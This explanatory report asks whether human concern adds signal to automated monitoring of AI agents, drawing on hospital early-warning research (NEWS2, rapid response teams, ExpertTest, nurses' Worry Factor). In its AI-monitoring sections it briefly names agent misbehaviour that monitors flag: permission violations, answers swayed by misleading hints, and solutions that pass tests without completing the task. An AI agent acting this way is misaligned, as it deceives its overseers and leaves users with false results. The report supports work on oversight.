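# Does human concern add signal to automated monitoring of AI agents? Evidence from hospital early warning

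## How are hospital patients and AI agents watched for trouble?

Hospitals use early warning systems to detect when patients on ordinary wards are deteriorating, or getting seriously worse. Researchers usually measure deterioration as death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Nurses take each patient's vital signs at intervals, and a fixed table converts the readings into an early warning score that rises with the patient's risk. Many of these systems also make some allowance for concern, meaning the judgement of someone at the bedside that something is wrong, whether or not they can say why.

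Companies that run AI agents use a broadly similar system. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or email. Automated monitors are programs, often language models themselves, that check the agent's actions and flag suspect behaviour. Human observers, who may be users, operators, reviewers or outsiders affected by the agent, see some of the same work. They too may feel that something is wrong before they can say what it is.

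### Vital signs and the score

Britain's standard score is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which the Royal College of Physicians launched in 2012 and revised in 2017 as NEWS2. NHS England now requires NEWS2 in acute hospitals and ambulance services, according to the systematic review *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*. Under the College's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), staff score each of six signs from 0, for a reading in the healthy range, to 3, for the readings furthest from it. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more points, so the total runs from 0 to 20.

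This example uses an invented patient, a 70-year-old woman two days after a bowel operation. The bands below come from the College's scoring chart, as reprinted in *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* (Woolfe Loftus, Smith and Aitken, 2025).

| Sign | Her reading | Band | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiration rate | 22 a minute | 21–24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 94–95% | 1 |
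| Extra oxygen | none | air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 mmHg | 111–219 | 0 |
| Pulse | 96 a minute | 91–110 | 1 |
| Consciousness | alert | alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 37.8 °C | 36.1–38.0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **4** |

The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) bases the response on the patient's total score. A patient who scores 0 may go twelve hours between sets of readings. At 4 points, the patient needs a new set within four to six hours, and a registered nurse decides whether anyone else should come. At 5, the nurse must tell the medical team at once and ask for an urgent assessment, and the readings become hourly. At 7, a team with critical-care skills comes and monitoring becomes continuous. Any single reading worth 3 points also requires hourly checks and a doctor's review, however low the total.

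Now suppose that in the evening she seems muddled about where she is. New confusion scores 3, which raises her total from 4, where a nurse decides how to respond, to 7, which calls for an emergency response. The College warns that such confusion may be subtle, and it tells staff to assume the confusion is new if they cannot decide. The supposedly objective score therefore already includes a nurse's judgment of the patient's manner. The other inputs depend on people too, since somebody has to count the breaths. Woolfe Loftus and colleagues cite an ethnographic study in which 42% of nursing staff's actions in detecting and reporting deterioration departed from the NEWS protocol. The lapses included inaccurate respiration rates.

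The score deliberately excludes pain and urine output, which are recorded elsewhere on the patient's chart. A Royal College of Physicians working group took the weights from a review of older scores and adjusted them by clinical opinion. When choosing the thresholds, the College considered that triggering too readily would overwhelm hospitals and discredit the score, while triggering too rarely would miss the chance to treat patients early.

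### The team, and the right to call it

A warning score helps a patient only if someone responds to it. In many hospitals, a rapid response team of intensive-care doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists goes to patients who are getting worse outside intensive care. *Development of Job Standards for Nurse‐Led Rapid Response Teams* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces the first such team to Liverpool Hospital in Australia in 1990. The older cardiac arrest teams were designed to respond after a patient's heart or breathing had stopped.

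*Outcomes and predictors of in-hospital mortality* (Galindo, Midega and colleagues, 2025) lists the criteria for calling for help at a private hospital in São Paulo. Staff dial a single number if a patient's oxygen saturation drops below 90%, if breathing, pulse or blood pressure crosses set limits, if the patient has a seizure or an altered neurological state, or if an older score called MEWS exceeds 6. They may also call because a staff member is "worried". The team that responds aims to arrive within five minutes.

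This "worried" criterion lets a person summon critical-care staff to a patient whose vital signs look normal. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital that put the criterion at the top of a red poster on every ward and let even social workers and speech therapists make the call. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, found that some hospitals accept worry alone as sufficient, some count it as one item in a combined score (so vital signs must usually be worsening too), and some do not recognise it at all.

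Concern about a patient adds no points to the NEWS2 score, but any concern should prompt an urgent clinical review "irrespective of the NEWS". A professional who thinks the score is too high must take the matter to a more senior colleague. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* describes hospitals with looser practice, where sufficiently senior ward nurses can stand down an alert for a score of 5 or more, for instance when a treatment plan is already in place, because the on-call team could not otherwise cope with the number of alerts.

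Staff do use worry as a reason to call the team. Galindo and colleagues studied 3,841 patients in São Paulo whom the team moved to intensive care or to a step-down unit (a level of care between a general ward and intensive care). Staff had given worry as a reason for the call in 64.2% of cases, and as the only reason in 22.2%. These figures don't prove that worry finds sick patients, because the study left out calls that didn't end in a transfer, and the team that the worried staff had called also decided whether to transfer the patient.

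### What an agent does and who sees it

A person gives an AI agent a task. The agent's model names a tool and writes an instruction for it, such as a command to run or a page to open, often after reasoning in plain text. Software carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next step. This loop repeats until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

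The software can save the instructions, the reasoning, every tool call and every result in a record that researchers call a trajectory. The agent also leaves traces elsewhere, in changed files, sent emails and the access logs of websites it visited. A trajectory is much more complete than a chart that a nurse fills in every four hours, but there are far too many trajectories for people to read them all. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covered tens of millions in five months.

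*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic design of an automated monitor for AI agents. A language model receives the original task and the agent's solution or trajectory, with or without the agent's reasoning, and classifies it as misbehaviour or benign. In a stricter version, the model must also quote the passage that shows the misbehaviour. Misbehaviour in the test set includes clear permission violations, answers influenced by a misleading hint, and solutions that technically pass a test without completing the task. Other monitors return a suspicion score, and the operator chooses the threshold, much as the College did for NEWS.

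People monitor an AI agent at several points, starting when they approve its actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users keep clicking and stop paying attention to what they approve. The developer Simon Willison thinks it is clear that asking users to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour.

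Many users stop approving each action and instead step in when they see fit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), using data through early 2026, found that new Claude Code users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are watching actively. That may be right, but interruptions are a poor measure of concern, because the most common reason for them was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

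Across Anthropic's wider traffic, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, so people were scarcer where the work was harder to follow. (Claude made these classifications, from single tool calls, and a person "involved" may have looked at very little.)

Reviewers come later and see mostly what a monitor sends them. OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in those five months, many of them triggered by staff who were deliberately provoking the agents, and safety and security teams reviewed them. No real conversation reached the top severity level. Outsiders come last and see only the result, not the agent's trajectory. An outsider might be a website owner who finds strange entries in a form, or someone who receives an email that no human meant to send.

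### Five measures of accuracy

The same few numbers describe any detector, whether it is a score, a monitor or an uneasy nurse. Suppose that agents complete 10,000 runs, that 50 of these are bad, and that a monitor sorts them like this (the figures are invented):

| | Bad runs | Harmless runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 398 | 438 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,552 | 9,562 |
| All | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

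Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 398 of 9,950, or 4%. (Yang and colleagues report a miss rate, which is 100% minus sensitivity, and call the false-positive rate the false alarm rate.) Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are bad, here 40 of 438, or about 9%. The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 80% divided by 4%, or 20.

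About ten of every eleven alarms from this monitor are false, even though most people would call it a good one, because bad runs are rare. There are 199 harmless runs for each bad one, so the odds that a random run is bad are 1 to 199. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of 20, giving 20 to 199, or roughly 1 to 10. The same monitor's alarms would be right about 1% of the time if only 5 runs in 10,000 were bad, and 95% of the time if half were. Yang and colleagues used a half-and-half mix, pairing each of their 1,505 bad examples with a harmless one. That is a sensible way to measure both kinds of error, but the mix is very different from what a working monitor encounters.

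AUROC, the fifth measure, applies to detectors that give a score. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It summarizes performance over every possible threshold but does not account for how rare bad cases are, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still send reviewers mostly false alarms when bad cases are rare.

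Real hospitals also get many false alerts for each true one. In *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units*, Torvik, Nymo and colleagues (2025) studied a 200-bed Norwegian hospital with 0.54 such transfers per 100 patient-days, close to the rate in the invented example. NEWS reached 5 or more in the 24 hours before 164 of the 264 transfers, a sensitivity of 62%. But the wards recorded 12,212 scores of 5 or more in a year, and only about 2% of the days on which a patient newly crossed that threshold led to a transfer. A threshold of 7 would have cut the number of high scores to 4,282, but also reduced the sensitivity to 46%. Woolfe Loftus and colleagues cite research that found 19 false alerts for each true one in a higher-care unit in the Netherlands.

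These figures somewhat understate how well NEWS works. One sick patient produces many high scores, and the 12,212 came from 2,077 admissions. Judging alerts by transfer is also harsh. If a doctor responds to a score of 6 by starting antibiotics and the patient recovers on the ward, the alert was useful but is still counted as false.

### Two questions about concern

Nurses' concern may predict which patients deteriorate without predicting the cases that the score misses. Langkjaer, Bundgaard and colleagues (2022), in *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score*, watched Danish nurses begin their shifts by copying each patient's current and earlier scores onto a piece of paper that they kept in a pocket. A nurse who feels uneasy because she has written down a score of 8 will often be right while adding no new information. But one nurse in the study also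 insisted that she had to see the patient to form a real impression, and what she notices there may not be in the record.

Concern adds signal if it still carries information once the score is known. To detect this, a study has to compare patients with similar scores. The score certainly leaves room for added signal. In the Norwegian hospital, 100 of the 264 patients transferred to intensive care had stayed below 5 for the whole preceding day, including 13 of the 15 with acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart). Something other than a high score prompted those transfers. It may have been a nurse's concern, but it may also have been a heart tracing or a blood test.

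For AI agents, the harder question is whether a user, reviewer or outsider notices bad runs that the monitor has passed as harmless. The clinical studies can inform an answer only by analogy, and the analogy needs checking. A nurse stands next to the patient and has usually seen other people get worse in the same way, while a Claude Code user who has switched off approvals may be looking at another window.

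## How can one tell whether a person's concern adds to an automated score?

Concern adds signal to a score if, among patients with the same score, those who cause concern get worse more often than those who don't. This claim is easy to confuse with two others. Concern is accurate if the patients who cause it get worse more often than other patients do. It is more accurate than the score if a hospital that used concern alone would make fewer mistakes than one that used the score alone.

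A hospital that already has a score mainly needs to know whether a person's concern adds signal to it. Concern can be accurate without adding any, and a person sometimes adds signal despite performing worse than the score.

### A poor forecaster with useful information

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give an invented example in which an outcome Y has three parts:

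Y = X + U + noise

In this example, Y is how ill a patient will be tomorrow, X is what the chart shows, and U is something that only a person at the bedside can notice. X falls anywhere between −2 and 2, U falls anywhere between −1 and 1, and the noise has a variance of 1. The algorithm has X but not U, so its best forecast is X. The person notices both but uses only their signs, counting each as +1 or −1 and adding the two. The person is also inconsistent, which adds random error with a variance of 1.

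The algorithm's mean squared error is 1.33, of which 1 comes from the noise and 0.33 from the missing U. The person's is 2.67, twice as large, of which 0.33 comes from rounding off X, 0.33 from rounding off U, 1 from the noise and 1 from their own inconsistency. The best rescaling of their forecasts reduces the error only to 1.92.

A second person never notices U and forecasts from the sign of X alone, with the same inconsistency. This person's error is 0.33 from rounding off X, 0.33 from missing U, and the same 2 from noise and inconsistency, which again totals 2.67. Only the first person can add to the algorithm's forecast, but both have the same total error, so comparing their accuracy with the algorithm's cannot show which one to consult.

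The better-informed person offers a fairly modest improvement. An analyst could subtract the part of that person's forecast that X explains and add a quarter of the remainder to the algorithm's forecast. That would cut the algorithm's error from 1.33 to about 1.21.

### ExpertTest

Alur and colleagues designed a statistical test, ExpertTest, that can separate these two people. Its null hypothesis is that the person's judgement J is independent of the outcome Y given the score's inputs X (in symbols, Y ⊥ J | X). In other words, someone who already has X learns nothing more about Y from J. The test has four steps:

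1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the person's mistakes across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two judgements and leave the outcomes where they are. Then count the mistakes in this altered record.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, say 1,000. The p-value is the share of altered records with fewer mistakes than the real one, plus about half of any ties.

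A person who relies only on X has no basis for judging two cases with the same X differently. If they do so on a whim, which case gets which judgement is a matter of luck, so swapping the judgements should make them more accurate as often as less accurate. If swapping nearly always makes them less accurate, the person must have been using something outside X.

When judgements and outcomes are both yes-or-no, most pairs don't affect the test. A swap can change the number of mistakes only if exactly one case in the pair turned out badly and the person flagged exactly one. In each such pair, the person was either right about both cases or wrong about both. Under the null hypothesis these are equally likely, so the test is the same as testing whether a coin is fair.

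On simulated data from the example above, with 1,000 cases and 100 pairs, the test detected the hidden information 94% of the time at the usual 5% threshold. When Alur and colleagues matched the pairs on U as well, so that the person had nothing left to add, the test gave a false positive 3% of the time.

### Physicians and bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues then applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The automated score was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine inputs, including pulse, blood pressure, two blood tests and whether the patient has fainted. The human judgement was the physician's decision to admit the patient or send them home. A case counted as bad if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went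 home and was readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of cases were bad.

| Rule | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own decisions | 86% | 0.55 | 99% | 76% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 0.53 | 99% | 81% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 98% | 67% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 0.66 | 97% | 57% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 0.79 | 73% | 16% |

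Whether the physicians do worse than the score depends on how much a missed bleed matters compared with an unnecessary admission. The physicians' decisions are correct 55% of the time, against 79% for the score at its most accurate threshold. But comparing them on accuracy is unfair to the physicians, because that threshold would send home 27% of the patients who were in danger, which no emergency physician is trying to do. When both catch 99% of the patients in danger, the physicians have a slightly lower false-positive rate than the score.

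The result of ExpertTest doesn't depend on that choice. Alur and colleagues found 500 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs. Swapping the physicians' decisions within a pair made no difference in 477 pairs, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. Swapping made the physicians' record worse in 21 pairs and better in 2. If the decisions added no information beyond the nine inputs, at least 21 of those 23 swaps would make the record worse only about once in 30,000 times. With 1,000 identical pairs, swapping made the record worse in 42 and better in 2.

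This is strong evidence that the physicians had information the score lacked, but with only 23 informative pairs out of 500, it gives a poor idea of how much. It also doesn't show that the information was intuition, since either a hunch or a fact the score leaves out would pass the test. In the paper's own example, a physician might learn that a patient takes blood thinners, which the score ignores and the patient's record may not mention. A hospital could add a question about blood thinners to the form, but it couldn't do the same with a hunch.

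The test also becomes unreliable when the pairs are poor matches. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with three continuous inputs and an expert who had no hidden information. When they paired every case, however poor the match, the test wrongly reported expertise every time. Many of the 3,617 patients match exactly because only nine coarse inputs describe them, but two AI agents' trajectories will hardly ever match.

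### Using people where the algorithm can't tell cases apart

One way around the matching problem is to compare cases that the algorithm can't readily distinguish, even if they aren't identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, call a group of cases algorithmically indistinguishable if no algorithm in a chosen family can do much to separate the bad cases from the harmless ones within it. Formally, for every algorithm f in the family, the absolute covariance between its output f(X) and the outcome Y within the group is at most a small number α. The family might be a single score, in which case each group consists of patients with the same score, or it might be a set of eight competing models or every decision tree up to a certain depth.

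The method sorts cases into such groups and, within each group, fits a line that predicts the outcome from the human judgement. If the judgement carries no information in a group, the line is flat and the judgement doesn't affect the prediction. Alur and colleagues prove that, within each group, the line's squared error is lower than that of any algorithm in the family by at least four times the squared covariance between judgement and outcome, minus 2α.

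For example, suppose the algorithms can't tell 100 patients apart, and 50 of them are bad cases. An algorithm can do little better than give each patient a risk of 50%, for a squared error of 0.25. If a physician flags 50 of the patients, and 35 of those turn out to be bad cases, the covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.10, so the error should fall by at least 0.04. Giving flagged patients a risk of 70% and the others 30% does lower the error by 0.04, to 0.21.

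Alur and colleagues tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading algorithms and three radiologists to look for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. But in one group of 148 X-rays, all eight algorithms reported a collapse in every case. The radiologists correctly cleared 19% to 48% of the patients without a collapse in that group, but missed 7% to 27% of the real collapses.

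The radiologists had no hidden U, because they were looking at the same X-rays as the algorithms. They added a different way of reading them. But the "true" answers were the majority vote of five other radiologists. If radiologists share reading habits that have little to do with the patient's lung, those habits would count as skill.

The same approach gave a less impressive result for the bleeding patients. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) used seven large groups that no shallow decision tree could usefully divide, because grouping identical cases by the nine inputs split the training sample of 2,893 patients into 669 groups, most of them tiny. The physicians' decisions still correlated with outcomes within the seven groups. But using those decisions to improve predictions for the remaining 724 patients only reduced the squared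 error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, well within the margin of error. Concern can therefore add real signal that is too small to noticeably improve the average prediction.

It may be more useful to consult physicians selectively. One policy in the paper left the decision to physicians in one of the seven groups and automated the other 86% of decisions. Its false-positive rate was 53.6%, compared with 77.0% for the physicians. Its sensitivity was 97.4%, and Alur and colleagues warn that guidelines call for at least 99% from an automated rule. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best policies from 2,187 candidates using the same 724 patients for whom they report results.

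### Why formulas usually win

Research since the 1950s gives reason to doubt that experts have much to add. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones in a 1954 book and concluded that the evidence strongly favoured statistics, as *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) recounts. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled later studies of human health and behaviour. They found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. A later preface to Meehl's book, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reports that informal judgement was more accurate in no more than 5% of 136 studies.

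The evidence favoring formulas over human judgment is about as one-sided as evidence in psychology gets, but it mostly concerns whether people are more accurate than formulas, not whether they add to them. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, compare two ways of combining a given set of data about a person. If the clinician and the formula work from the same file, the clinician has no information that the formula lacks and can do better only by combining the data better, which people are bad at. A nurse at the bedside also collects data, so she can know things the formula doesn't.

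Meehl allowed an exception. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but a clinician knows that he has just broken his leg, the clinician should ignore the formula. According to the encyclopedia entry *Paul Meehl*, the example works because a broken leg is an objective fact, easy to establish, and very strongly linked to staying at home. Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have facts like that, and so should rarely overrule a valid formula.

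A broken leg is an extreme case of U. Most of what people notice is weaker and less certain, like U in the invented example, where the person's extra information deserved some weight but would have made a terrible replacement for the algorithm's forecast. So Meehl's warning about overruling formulas is compatible with concern adding signal. It does suggest that concern will usually do more good as another input to the assessment than as a veto. (Calling for help is different from overruling the score, since an unnecessary visit from a doctor costs much less than wrongly sending a patient home.)

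### When concern changes the outcome

All of these methods assume that the person's judgement does not affect what happens next, but on a hospital ward it usually does, and is supposed to.

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same score and 20 of them will need intensive care. A nurse picks 100 patients to worry about at random, so about 2 of the 20 are among them. She calls the rapid response team about all 100, and the team moves 8 of the other 98 to intensive care as a precaution. The hospital's records show transfers for 10 of the 100 patients who worried her (10%) and 18 of the other 900 (2%). Her concern seems to multiply the risk by five, though it contained no information. Transfer is a contaminated outcome here because her concern helped cause the transfers it seemed to predict.

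Effective treatment produces the opposite error. Suppose the nurse is very perceptive this time, and 10 of the 100 patients who worry her would have a cardiac arrest without treatment, compared with 18 of the other 900. The team she calls prevents 8 of the 10. In the records, 2% of patients in each group have arrests, so her concern appears to have no predictive value because the team prevented most of the arrests she anticipated.

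Many studies combine death, cardiac arrest and unplanned transfer into one outcome. Contamination makes concern look better at predicting transfers, while successful treatment makes it look worse at predicting deaths and arrests, and the combined figure doesn't show which effect is larger. Reporting each outcome separately helps but doesn't always settle the question. If concern predicts transfers but not deaths, the concern may be uninformative, or the team may be saving lives.

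The bleeding study has a version of this problem. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist, rather than the emergency physician, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed treatment to stop the bleeding. This helps, because the physician who made the prediction usually didn't choose the treatment that would confirm it. But a patient sent home counted as a bad case only if they died or were readmitted to the same hospital system with bleeding, while an admitted patient could also count as one by receiving treatment. Some of the 21 pairs in the physicians' favour may therefore have arisen because admission made a bad outcome more likely to be recorded. Alur and colleagues list judgements that affect outcomes as an important limitation of the test.

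The most reliable remedy would be to record people's concern without anyone acting on it, but this is rarely acceptable with sick patients. Researchers can instead have someone who doesn't know about the concern judge the outcome. They can also check whether the patient's condition worsened before anyone responded.

### What concern has to beat

How much signal concern adds depends on the score it is compared with, and concern will look better next to a poor score. If a study records only whether a patient's NEWS reached 7, a nurse's worry about a patient with a 6 rather than one with a 0 will seem to add information, although the full score would have easily separated the two patients. The same thing happens if the score is six hours old and the concern is fresh.

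Even an up-to-date score discards information. A pulse of 91 and a pulse of 110 both earn one point on NEWS. A nurse who notices that a patient's pulse has climbed from 91 to 110 knows something the total doesn't reflect, but an algorithm with access to the raw readings could detect the same change. In that case, her concern adds information to NEWS but not to the data already in the hospital's computers.

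Researchers can address this by repeating the test against increasingly strong comparisons, as Alur and colleagues did. When they matched 500 pairs of bleeding patients on the total score alone, swaps made the physicians' record worse in 21 pairs and better in 3. When they matched on the score's nine inputs, swaps made it worse in 21 and better in 2. When they used exact blood results, blood pressure and pulse instead of coarse bands, swaps made it worse in 23 and better in 3, although none of those pairs matched perfectly. The physicians' advantage therefore didn't come from reading the same numbers more precisely. An algorithm with more kinds of data might still have done as well as they did.

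### Scores that already contain suspicion

A more sophisticated score can create the reverse problem, because modern algorithms learn from hospital records, which contain many signs of what clinicians were thinking.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied lab tests and survival among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive about three years later. Of those tested at 4 pm, 93.0% with an abnormally low count and 91.4% with an abnormally high count were still alive. A normal result at 4 am was thus a worse sign than an abnormal one at 4 pm, since doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless a patient is ill. Early-morning tests are done mostly on patients already staying in hospital, which explained part of the difference but not all of it. For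 118 of 174 kinds of test, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

An algorithm can predict deaths surprisingly well from such traces alone. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million American hospital admissions. The models had patients' demographic and admission details and a list of what the hospital charged for on the first day, such as scans, tests and drugs, but no test results or vital signs. They predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, while the best published models, which used complete medical records, reached 0.95.

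Not all of that 0.89 reflects clinicians' suspicion. Age and other basic details accounted for much of it, many first-day charges are routine, and the published models covered different patients. Still, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues sensibly conclude that a model has to do clearly better than this before anyone can assume it gives doctors new information.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tests a widely used model without the clinicians' influence. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the software company Epic sells American hospitals a model that updates each patient's risk of it every 20 minutes. The researchers examined 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score up to a cut-off time, which they varied.

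| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before clinicians ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Most evaluations count predictions made up until the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test by then. (*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* similarly reports that 153 clinicians who read descriptions of real cases would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patients met a standard definition.) Before clinicians had acted, the model did no better than chance, and only about 5% of its alerts were right.

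The model's use of clinicians' orders probably explains only part of the drop. Earlier predictions are harder for any model, because less has happened to the patient and less has been recorded. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.15 over the same interval, and the 0.06 difference is a rough estimate of how much the Epic model gained from clinicians' suspicions.

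Such a score makes human concern look less useful than it is. Suppose a doctor becomes worried and orders a blood culture, the order raises the score, and a researcher then finds that the doctor's worry adds nothing once the score is known. The hospital might then rely on the score and pay less attention to the doctor, but the score would get worse if the doctor stopped ordering blood cultures. An automated monitor that reads an AI agent's whole conversation could mislead in the same way if it flags runs largely because the user has started to complain.

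NEWS is less vulnerable than the sepsis model, since its designers set the weights by hand and extra oxygen is the only treatment that adds points. But nurses can take extra readings from patients who worry them, and each one is another chance for the score to cross a threshold. Agniel and colleagues cite research in which patients whose nurses recorded vital signs more often were more likely to have a cardiac arrest. In studies of nurses' concern that use a patient's highest NEWS of the day, some of the score's predictive power may therefore come from the nurses' own vigilance.

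## Does nurses' worry predict deterioration beyond vital signs?

Nurses who worry about a patient are often reacting to the same changes that an early warning score measures. In their 2015 review of 18 studies, Douw and colleagues gathered 170 descriptions of what had alarmed nurses and reduced them to 37 signs in ten groups.

| Group | What nurses mentioned | Studies (of 18) | Does NEWS measure it? |
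|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | gasping, unable to finish a sentence | 9 | Partly |
| Circulation | paler than usual, clammy, cold feet | 9 | Partly |
| Temperature | shivering fits, fever | 3 | Partly |
| Mental state | vague, sleepy, not making sense | 9 | Partly |
| Agitation | restless, pressing the buzzer more often | 10 | No |
| Pain | new or worsening pain, often in the chest | 8 | No |
| Recovery off course | not eating, swollen abdomen | 7 | No |
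| Patient feels unwell | a feeling of impending doom | 2 | No |
| Nurse's impression | a strange look in the eyes | 11 | No |
| Knowing without a reason | gut feeling | 11 | No |

Four of the ten groups overlap with NEWS. In seven of the studies, nurses worried because of minor changes in vital signs. But the review also found that nurses sometimes worry about patients whose vital signs haven't changed.

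Gut feeling appears in 11 of the 13 studies that explored nurses' own accounts, but in none of the five that analysed calls nurses had made to a rapid response team because they were worried. Nurses made those calls for reasons such as breathlessness, chest pain and confusion. They may feel they need a presentable reason before they call, or they may usually have found one by then. The review doesn't show which explanation is right. It lists the signs that worry nurses, but not how often those signs were followed by deterioration.

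*When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) analyses how 22 articles use the idea of nurses' worry. It concludes that worry is both intuitive and deductive, because nurses sense things they can't easily describe but also assess the patient, process data and use scores. Worry depends above all on "knowing the patient", which gives the nurse a baseline for judging changes.

Nurses' worry could add signal by reflecting changes that NEWS misses. NEWS applies the same bands to everyone, so a pulse of 85 scores 0 even if the patient's pulse is normally 55. A nurse who has looked after that patient for three days may notice the difference. The nurse may also notice that a talkative patient has gone quiet, which NEWS does not score.

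Byrne and colleagues also describe a study in which many nurses did not call the rapid response team even though they were worried and knew the patient met the criteria. Records of calls therefore undercount worry. To measure how accurately worry predicts deterioration, researchers have to ask nurses about every patient, including those nobody calls about.

### The Worry Factor

*The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) studied nurses' worry on two medical and two surgical units at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Nurses rated each patient at the start of a shift and again whenever their worry changed. The rating, called the Worry Factor, runs from 0 to 4. A rating of 0 or 1 means the nurse doesn't think the patient is deteriorating, while 2 to 4 mean the nurse does, with increasing worry or certainty.

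The researchers collected 93% of the expected forms, covering 3,185 patients and 31,159 patient-shifts. A patient-shift is one patient during one shift of about eight hours.

| Rating | At start of shift | Reached during shift | Nurse called a clinician | Clinician came to the bedside | Rapid response call within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23,252 | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 6,639 | – | – | – | – |
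| 2 | 613 | 1,025 | 93% | 29% | 16% (2 or above) |
| 3 | 70 | 313 | 97% | 38% | 37% (3 or above) |
| 4 | 12 | 92 | 98% | 43% | 63% |

High worry was rare. Of the 487 ratings of 3 or 4, 405 were increases after the shift had begun, so a form that nurses filled in only at the start would have missed most of them.

Romero-Brufau and colleagues checked the ratings in two ways. First, they took the 492 suspected deteriorations, meaning every case rated 3 or 4 and every case rated 2 in which the nurse had asked a clinician to come. Three reviewers who had had no contact with the patient assessed each case without knowing the rating. In 380 cases (77%), at least two reviewers agreed that the patient was deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a physician's visit.

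That 77% is a positive predictive value, and a very good one compared with that of NEWS, which produces many false alerts. But the standard is easier to meet than transfer or death, because a patient who needed a doctor and recovered on the ward counts as a success for the nurse. We also can't estimate sensitivity from it, since the reviewers looked only at cases that nurses had already flagged.

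The second check was whether patients went to intensive care within 24 hours. The likelihood ratio was 17.8 for a rating of 3 or 4 and 40.4 for a rating of 4 alone. (The paper's discussion mistakenly gives 40.4 for ratings of 3 or more.) The AUROC was 0.92 when the researchers grouped the ratings into three levels and 0.96 when they used all five. Most of that gain must come from separating 0 from 1, because so few patients scored 3 or 4. Nurses apparently had useful information even about patients they didn't think were deteriorating.

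Even the highest worry rating was usually not followed by a transfer. Romero-Brufau and colleagues report a baseline transfer risk of 0.15% a day, or odds of about 1 to 670. Multiplying those odds by 40.4 gives about 1 to 16, which matches the 5.8% daily risk they report for patients with a rating of 4. The risk was 2.6% for ratings of 3 and 4 together.

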